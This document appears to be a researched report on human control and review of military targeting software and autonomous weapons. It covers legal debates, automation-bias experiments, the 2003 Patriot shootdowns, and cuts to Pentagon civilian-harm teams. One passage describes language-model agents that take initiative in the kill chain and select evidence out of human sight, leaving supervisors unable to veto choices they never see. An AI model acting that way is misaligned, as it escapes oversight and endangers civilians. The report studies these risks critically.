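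Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, thinks this reads too much into the rules. He argues that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it, and that future weapons might do it just as well or better. He quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the human-centred approach a product of the law's history rather than something that must always hold.

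Article 57 never mentions human judgement, as Jensen rightly says, but it places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and the states that wrote it in 1977 can only have meant people. Software might do the calculation, but those people would still need good grounds for relying on it at that place and time. This requirement is weaker than Article 36's, and tight limits on the area and duration of the weapon's operation would make it easier to meet.

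### The case against the concept

Jensen's main objection is that asking how much control people have distracts from whether the weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools in this dispute. One sees meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps weapons comply with existing law. The other, which they call "maximalist", sees it as an additional rule, so a weapon could be illegal for lack of control even if it broke no other rule.

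The two schools would disagree about a weapon whose attacks were always lawful, but nobody has such a weapon, and anyone who did would struggle to prove it. Outsiders usually learn late, if at all, what a commander knew and expected before an attack, whereas limits on a weapon's area, duration and supervision can be checked before anyone is hurt. So even someone who, like Jensen, cares only about whether attacks are lawful has a practical reason to regulate control. This reason supports particular limits more than it supports the phrase "meaningful human control".

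The American Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Judgment" has an advantage over "control", because a person can exercise it before launch and then have no influence over the missile in flight, as with most projectiles. The phrase also allows the level of judgment to differ between a ship and a town. But "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and Article 36 once listed "appropriate" among the words that express the same idea. The directive's main strength is its detailed requirements for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, an interface that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, and protection against tampering. An inspector could check each of these, although under the directive the inspector would work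 for the same department that wants the weapon.

Supporters and critics of "meaningful human control" both complain that the term is vague. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted that people were already using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". Some applied it to the weapon system as a whole and others to its critical functions. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, took it to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. A government could thus promise meaningful human control over its weapon systems without promising it over any particular attack, which is the loophole Article 36 had set out to close.

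Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, supports the standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement, and proposes a test with three factors. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* starts from the arguments for control, which are based on the laws of war, responsibility and dignity. It derives three jobs for a person from them: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, to answer for the attack, and to make the moral decision. This makes it easier to see what a particular arrangement lacks. The man with the light bulb, for example, might take the blame, but he can't act as a fail-safe or make the moral decision.

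A rule can work even if its wording is vague. The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and armed forces have built procedures and training around it, although the procedures took decades to develop and states still disagree about individual strikes. A treaty that only required control to be meaningful would leave each government to judge its own weapons. Human Rights Watch now divides meaningful control into parts that are easier to verify, such as whether the operator understands the system and can intervene, how reliable the system is, and how far and how long it may operate.

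### Command instead of control

Two papers from 2026 start from the fact that software is taking over more than the final attack, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" suggests a person micromanaging a fairly simple machine, and that the human role should move from control towards command as robots do more. Their model is Australian military doctrine, which defines command by responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, and control more narrowly as making sure that others carry out orders.

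They build on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that outcome. A commander of robots would similarly set the intent, roles and constraints, and monitor progress. This fits Ekelhof's finding that much of the control comes early, and is more realistic than expecting one person to supervise every movement of fifty drones.

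Mission command, however, relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. A lieutenant who arrives at a village and finds a wedding where the order mentioned a command post knows that the order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles. If the machine cannot recognize the wedding, calling the human role "command" accurately describes the drone's freedom of action but does not protect the guests.

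Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, examines agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent breaks a goal into steps, carries them out with other software and sensors, checks the results and tries again. The "kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic argues that the features that make these agents attractive to armed forces also make human judgement ineffectual in the parts of the chain where they work. The most important of these features are initiative (the agent chooses its next step without human approval) and interpretation (it decides what an order or a set of conflicting reports means).

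In one of her examples, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. An older system would have needed someone to program that goal in advance. The agent chooses which data to examine, finds a little blue in the images from three cameras that matches the hostage's clothing, and returns an answer with a probability. If the commander then approves an attack on the other trucks, a human has made the decision using evidence that the agent selected and judged sufficient.

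Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with this, and that there is no public evidence of such an agent at the core of Lattice, the American company Anduril's battle-management software. But she quotes the US Defense Department's artificial intelligence strategy of January 2026, in which the department promises to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

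Generals have always depended on staff officers to filter reports and interpret orders, but a general can ask an officer why she discounted a patrol's report, and she can lose her job over the answer. An agent can also give an explanation, though it may not describe how the agent reached its result. The agent also works much faster than a staff, so it makes far more of these choices than anyone could question.

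Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. She considers banning their use for combining battlefield data and managing battles, but rejects a ban as unrealistic and turns to ways of reducing the risk. If her diagnosis is right, approving the final target is not enough to preserve a minimum of human agency. People would also have to decide which evidence the agent may disregard, what an ambiguous order means, and when the search for information should stop. These decisions take time, and armed forces want the agents mainly to save time.

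## How well do people supervise targeting software?

A person with the final say over a target can protect civilians only by noticing when the software is wrong, and people often fail to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads analysts to make errors of omission, such as overlooking a family in a courtyard because the software did not flag anyone there, and errors of commission, such as approving an attack on a farmer because the software labelled him a fighter.

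### Why people stop checking

Checking reliable software takes effort and rarely turns up a mistake. After 200 correct proposals, an analyst has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make supervisors less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

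Errors of omission are especially hard to avoid because the operator must watch for something that almost never happens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on the US Army's Patriot air defence system. He quotes a general who described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the operator has to work out what is happening, with less practice than someone who does the whole job by hand. Time pressure and a heavy workload make errors more likely, since accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way to finish. Training can help or harm, depending on whether it teaches operators where the machine fails or just tells them to trust it.

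People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Teaching operators to distrust the machine would therefore cause some deaths as well as prevent some.

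### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot crews' task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

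The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile as it descended. The battery sent the electronic signal that prompts a friendly aircraft to identify itself, but received no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that British investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, which had appeared to the crew to be working normally.

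The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. In its summary of the British inquiry, the UK Ministry of Defence said the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were far too loose for the threat Iraq posed.

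The crew had a minute, but the software's label and the missing reply both wrongly indicated a threat. US Central Command found that the crew, which killed two allies, had followed its procedures and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Following procedures may not prevent such deaths if the procedures rely on a wrong classification.

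After this, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. That rule was in force on 2 April, when Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18 mentioned earlier. The tactical director at battalion headquarters had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only meant to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so his order amounted to an order to fire.

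CNA adds that an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot had not matched this report to its own track. CNA says the software mistook the jet for a missile, but Hawley says radar interference created a false track and the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

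The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Some 60 batteries were monitoring these flights, which could have created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare fault was likely to matter. The board found that a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to these conditions, and recommended more operator control.

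*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army, traces the problem further back. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix this, and operator training did not cover it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. The Army has since taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

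### What the experiments measured

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft.

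In most rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched over 25 per cent of the time. With AI advice, people also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft.

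These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not rates of automation bias. Participants also had reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For their main results, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could have worked out the right answer from the picture.

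| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public sample to follow bad advice, and this held after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the public sample had taken part three years earlier. The cadets were also future officers doing a classroom exercise, so the result may not hold for operators near the end of a night shift.

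Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but they may have included rounds they meant to exclude. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. However, their 516 cadet rounds almost exactly match the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 44 per cent ≈ 519). If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer.

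Neither experiment tested errors of omission, since the adviser always offered an identification, and neither used a language model. Both also deliberately made the advice right only about half the time, so a participant who ignored all of it would have been no less accurate on average. Ignoring software that was right 95 per cent of the time would lead to avoidable errors.

### When a veto is empty

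A supervisor's veto is useful only if the supervisor has time to use it, information that does not come from the software, and a realistic chance of being right when they disagree with the software. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 950 are valid and 50 are mistakes. The supervisor is equally good at recognising valid targets and mistakes, and their errors are independent of the software's.

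| Supervisor | Mistaken targets still attacked | Valid targets stopped | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | No vetoes |
| Right 80% of the time | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| Right 90% of the time | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Right 98% of the time | 1 | 19 | 72% |

The supervisor who is right 80 per cent of the time prevents 40 attacks on the wrong target, but more than four in five of that supervisor's vetoes are mistaken. A commander who counts correct decisions would prefer the supervisor who approves everything, because that supervisor is right 950 times out of 1,000 instead of 800. The people those 40 attacks would have hit would prefer the supervisor who checks. If the armed force reprimands officers for every valid target they veto, the officers will soon learn to approve everything.

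The example assumes that the supervisor has better information than some would have. A supervisor who sees only the software's screen probably misses what the software misses, and a good score on ordinary cases would not help with the cases the software gets wrong. The language-model agents that Davidovic examines could make this worse because they select and interpret the evidence themselves, and supervisors can't veto choices they don't see.

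For about 20 years, American air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever rules apply to its operators.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to make people verify the software's answer. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about the output and check it independently. For example, an analyst could be required to record a judgement from the raw images before seeing the software's label. The aircraft experiments used this order but did not compare it with showing the advice first.

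A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but a delay helps only if new information arrives or somebody uses the time to look for it. The standby rule was also a delay, but a single misunderstood order ended it without anyone examining the track. Delay can also make a weapon useless. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every shot. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly. There is usually more time before a planned attack on a house.

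**Showing uncertainty** has mixed support. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so they were paying attention to its reliability. The description made no significant difference to how often comparable young civilians switched. It covered the system as a whole, and neither experiment tested a warning that a particular identification was doubtful. Romeo and Conti found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

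A **second source** helps only if it is independent and reaches the person who decides. Two independent checks that each miss one mistake in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but they may still miss one in ten if both rely on the same old telephone record. In the F/A-18 case, the correct identification already existed on another aircraft, but the Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks between systems were missing.

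Managers could mix known errors in with real proposals to see whether supervisors catch them. The evidence that these **inserted test cases** would keep supervisors alert is indirect and comes from the finding that people check less when software is always accurate. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people lose trust in a usually reliable system once they see it fail, so too many test cases could lead supervisors to reject good advice. The main benefit of test cases may be that an armed force would learn how many mistakes its supervisors miss. The software would have to block the fake targets from reaching a weapon.

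The case for giving each person fewer targets rests mostly on arithmetic. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst has 48 minutes for each of 10 targets, but less than 5 minutes for each of 100. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also support the case, but they combined less time with worse pictures, so they do not isolate the effect of time. Armed forces often buy this software to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues report that, with 20 people, an American unit using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. They also doubt reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve each target. Even if officers had longer, the extra time would help only if they used it to check something the software had not supplied.

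### Would people do better alone?

People also make fatal errors without such software, as the attacks in Kunar and Uruzgan showed. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 per cent) in the 2003 fighting in Iraq. On 28 March that year, two American pilots saw orange markings on a convoy near Basra and wondered whether these were the panels that allied vehicles carried. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots then decided that the markings were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

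Cases like this show that errors would still occur without the software, but they do not show whether supervised software makes fewer. To find out, researchers would need to give the same test cases to trained operators working alone, to the software alone, and to operators supervising the software. The test cases would need known answers and a realistic mix of military targets and civilians, including some that the software labels wrongly and some that it fails to flag. The trial would also have to last longer than ten rounds of aircraft pictures, so that operators have time to get bored and come to trust the software.

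The researchers would have to count attacks on the wrong people separately from missed valid targets, since a single accuracy score would combine the two kinds of error. They could then see how many of the software's mistaken attacks the supervisors stopped and how many new mistakes the supervisors added. If supervisors stopped almost none of the mistaken attacks, their approval would offer civilians little protection, even if the software made fewer mistakes than people working alone.

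## What can reviewers inside a military check?

Other people in the same armed force may catch a mistake that the operator misses. Lawyers and testers examine a weapon before it enters service, advisers and civilian-harm specialists look at a planned attack, and analysts study the result. Each sees only part of an operation, and few can stop it.

### Before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state organises its own review and need not publish the result. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

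Reviewers can study the design, the intended use and the test results. They can judge whether a crew can aim the weapon at a military target and limit its effects, and they can recommend conditions, such as using it only at sea. They cannot judge whether a particular attack two years later will be proportionate, because they do not know who will be near the target. A commander makes that judgement later for an ordinary bomb, but an autonomous weapon's software makes part of that decision, so the reviewers have to predict how it will behave in places where nobody has tried it.

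*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on eleven interviews with operational, legal and technical specialists in the Dutch military, found that a robust Article 36 review of an autonomous weapon has limited feasibility. Schipper also examined the proposed Glassbox framework, under which reviewers audit a system's observable behaviour instead of trying to understand its inner workings. He thinks this helps, but less so with distinction and proportionality. A tester can easily record whether a weapon stayed inside its search area, but would need an agreed right answer for each test before recording whether it respected proportionality. Eleven interviews in one country cannot show how well other armed forces manage, but all of them would face this difficulty.

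The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for the autonomous weapons it covers. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes the department's lawyers and its director of operational testing advises them. These officials can stop a weapon, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive their review if there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the department to report any waiver to lawmakers. The directive covers only weapons, so software that only proposes targets does not need this approval.

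Operational testers try the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. They have the best view of how the software behaves, and commanders depend on their results. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that a commander who is legally responsible for a system needs it to be predictable. She also discusses a non-binding declaration, endorsed by 54 states when she wrote, which says that defence personnel should be able to audit the data sources, methods and documentation of military AI. But testers usually cannot make anyone act on what they find. Patriot, for example, was used in war in 2003 with a fault that tests had already revealed.

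Testing also takes a lot of cases. In the earlier example of a road with few military vehicles, the recogniser had to flag no more than about 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 by mistake. If it makes no mistakes in a test, testers can be 95 per cent confident that:

true error rate < 3 ÷ number of vehicles tested (approximately)

Reviewers would therefore need to see the weapon tested on about 6,000 civilian vehicles with no false alarms. Even then, the result would hold only if the test vehicles were a fair sample of the traffic on the road where the weapon will be used.

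### Why an update needs a new review

When engineers change a line of ordinary code, they can often work out which functions the change affects. This is harder when they retrain a recogniser, because retraining adjusts many of its internal numbers at once. An update that teaches it to detect a new army lorry might also make it worse at telling ambulances from other vans, and the 6,000 successes were recorded with the old version. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires new testing after a change to the system's operating state, including one that results from machine learning.

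This is hard to do in a war. When defenders disguise their targets, as Ukrainians have done with propane tanks, an attacker will want to retrain the software within days. An armed force could rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and reserve a full legal review for larger changes, such as a new type of target. However, developers who see the same tests repeatedly may improve the software only on those tests, so the testers would have to keep some cases secret and add new ones. A weapon that kept learning after launch would be even harder to review, because nobody would have tested the version that attacked.

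### During planning

Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser who reviews a planned strike can read the target file, the rules of engagement and the collateral damage estimate, then judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm looks excessive. The adviser usually cannot check whether the file is still accurate. If a building listed as a command post has become a clinic, legal advice based on the file will not protect the people inside, even if the legal reasoning is sound.

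The commander decides, but a lawyer's objection can in practice block a strike, as it did in 2001 when American officers wanted to fire at Mullah Omar. This influence depends on how safe lawyers feel objecting. The Intercept (2026) lists the firing of the military's top lawyers among the ways Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Pentagon weakened civilian protection. Other lawyers still advise commanders, but junior ones may now be more reluctant to object to a general's plans.

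Civilian-harm teams look more closely at the people near a target. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, they map the civilian environment, assess whether non-combatants are present and develop lower-risk options. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that in some cases the staff acted as a "red team", a group that challenges a plan, and pushed back on strikes. Part of a red team's job is to look for mistaken identification. The collateral damage estimate leaves this out, so red teams could fill a large gap.

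These teams give advice but have no veto. Their review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory, so a command could leave them out. Central Command did so before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists would have to do most of their work on an autonomous weapon before launch. A map that shows when children walk to school can help a commander choose the weapon's operating hours and search area. The lawyer would have to assess every attack those limits allow, instead of one target file.

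### Watching the attack

Staff who watch live video can notice a family arriving after the lawyers have finished. They cannot see who is inside a building, and bad weather can leave them with no picture, as in Mosul. Their warning also has to reach the person who decides, and others may weaken it on the way. In Uruzgan, analysts reported children in the convoy, but the drone crew played this down to the ground force.

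When a weapon loses its link, the staff monitoring it lose its camera feed and can no longer call it off. Another drone may still film the area. If it shows a bus pulling up beside the target, staff could try to warn the passengers or, in theory, shoot down their own weapon, but there is rarely time for either. Without another drone, staff have only the launch plan and a clock to work out where the weapon should be and when it should switch off, and they can't tell whether it has found anything.

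Two Dutch advisory bodies, whose wording Schipper quotes, defined an autonomous weapon as one whose attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot stay within its intended time and area must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. A weapon without a communications link cannot request input, so it must end the engagement. Nobody can observe whether it does, so testing beforehand matters more than monitoring on the day.

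American military doctrine may give more people the role of monitoring AI. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the revision describes future systems.

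### After the attack

American battle damage assessment has three phases. The first establishes whether the weapon hit and what it physically damaged, the second whether the target can still function, and the third how the attack affected the larger enemy system and the mission. Cohen reports in the CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out the third phase, using all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence.

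The assessment mainly measures success against the enemy. If a bomb destroys exactly the house named in the file, the first two phases can record a success even though the wrong family lived there. The third phase is more likely to reveal the error because it draws on more sources, but it does not always take place. By early July 2026, the Pentagon had not asked for it after the Minab strike.

The agency also has reason to be careful about volunteering bad news. In 2025, it carried out a third-phase analysis of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without an express request from Central Command. It found that the strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, as President Trump had claimed. The finding reached the press and angered the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen relies on anonymous sources for much of this account.

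In civilian casualty assessments, reviewers check whether an attack harmed civilians. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) found that most of the American commands had set up cells for this work, but only a few had tested them in exercises, and the cells' staff lacked training. The Joint Staff had not given the cells minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consider. The Army stopped funding a planned database meant to standardise the records. The Intercept (2026) reported that in May 2026 the commander in charge of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

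Internal assessments can still produce embarrassing results. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, though its count left out everyone killed in airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. ProPublica attributes the 153 deaths to the air campaign in Yemen, where two strikes caused most of them.

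An autonomous weapon would make these assessments harder. To find out why it attacked a lorry, an assessor would need to know what its sensors detected and how closely that matched the target profile. A loitering munition without a link cannot transmit its record before it destroys itself. The military that launched it would then have the launch settings, perhaps some imagery from another aircraft, and whatever survives in the wreckage, which may be on enemy territory. Schipper identifies three main weaknesses that these weapons expose in Dutch practice, one of which is the erosion of accountability in reviews after use.

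### How the United States built civilian-harm teams and then cut them

In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after the military misidentified its target. The following January, the Secretary of Defense ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the department published it in August 2022. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives and drew on nine earlier studies. Commands hired specialists, the Army restarted a red-team course, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence provided research and training. Congress required the centre by law.

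The programme had problems before it was cut. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General judged in February 2025 that the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives (an appendix lists only six). Slow hiring had caused delays, the steering committee had not assigned responsibility for each action until December 2024, and people who tested the database found it unusable. The Joint Staff had also failed to standardise how certain intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. Without that standard, two commands can both report a "positive" identification with different degrees of certainty, which affects every other check.

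Early in 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. According to ProPublica, nine chose the staff cut, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". That February, the acting policy chief and the Army's leadership had separately proposed large reductions. By April 2026, Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision, but the programme had lost its funding and most of its staff.

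Published figures for the staff cuts differ. The Los Angeles Times reports a cut of roughly 90 per cent across a number of teams, to fewer than 20 people, with Central Command's team going from 10 to 1. ProPublica reports a fall from a little under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, with Central Command's team going from 16 to 1. The 16 may include vacant posts. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays an investigation by The Intercept, says the centre itself shrank from 40 people to 9. It also reports that when the monitoring group Airwars tried to submit evidence of casualties, Southern Command said it had no infrastructure to deal with such reports.

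Officials have given several reasons. Hegseth told generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. In December 2025, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote to the inspector general that the department still complied with the law because it had appointed a responsible official and kept full-time staff at the centre. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) describes a hearing at which Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the programme seemed to be "gutted".

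Lawyers and targeting analysts do some of the same work as these teams, but neither group normally studies who uses a street or looks for evidence that the target has been misidentified, so redundancy is not a good reason to cut the teams. Central Command was well placed to notice any duplication, and it wanted to keep its team. However, commanders tend to defend their own staff, and nobody has published a figure for how many mistakes these teams prevented. The department made such a figure less likely when it rejected a recommendation in 2024 from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to set measures of the programme's performance.

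The Pentagon now uses software for some of its civilian protection work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. Service members also assess the civilian environment with Palantir's Maven Smart System and another tool, AskSage, according to Truthout. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection". Software could well search old imagery faster than a team of ten. But Maven also helps staff prepare the target lists, and if the civilian assessment relies on the same outdated record as the target proposal, it will repeat the mistake. The official's claim would need to be tested on targets with known errors.

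The inspector general's office is also an internal reviewer, and its experience shows how little such a reviewer may be able to do. Policy officials refused to let its staff observe a steering committee meeting or open the tool that tracked the programme's progress. Both of its recommendations were unresolved when it published the report. Just Security notes that concerns about the office's political independence followed the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. Even so, the report says the department may not be complying with a policy that federal law requires.

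In April 2026, Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the earlier number, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. ProPublica reports that his memo said this would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed, all of which come after an attack. Regional commands would get their specialists back, but those specialists would prevent harm only if commanders let them see targets beforehand.

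### Can suppliers check how the military uses their software?

A company that supplies AI can forbid certain uses in its contract, build blocks into the software or assign its own staff to the customer. In 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disagreed with the Pentagon over contract restrictions. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Anthropic's statement that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also said it would challenge in court any decision to designate it a "supply chain risk". Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic rejected. He described it as a contract that refers to existing legal authorities and includes agreed safety mechanisms.

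OpenAI says its agreement rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It keeps control of its safety software, provides its models only through the cloud, and has "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop", meaning staff with security clearances. It argues that these arrangements make its limits easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract. It also told the government that Anthropic should not receive the supply-chain label.

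The cloud restriction has a practical effect, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a distant data centre. Staff could still use the model to help choose a target before launch, and a ban on directing autonomous weapons would not cover such advice.

AI Spectrum India describes the cleared staff "in the loop" as engineers and safety researchers who support the deployment. Being in the loop in this sense does not mean approving each attack. These staff might notice someone using a model in a forbidden way. To check a strike, they would also need the target file, enough military knowledge to question it, and the authority to make a commander wait.

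The contract, as AI Spectrum India summarises it, allows uses that comply with American law and department policy, but the department can rewrite that policy. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders faster adoption of AI and requires updates to existing policy. A limit that the supplier spells out in the contract should last longer than one that refers to the customer's rules, though Anthropic's case shows that the customer may refuse to sign a contract with such a limit.

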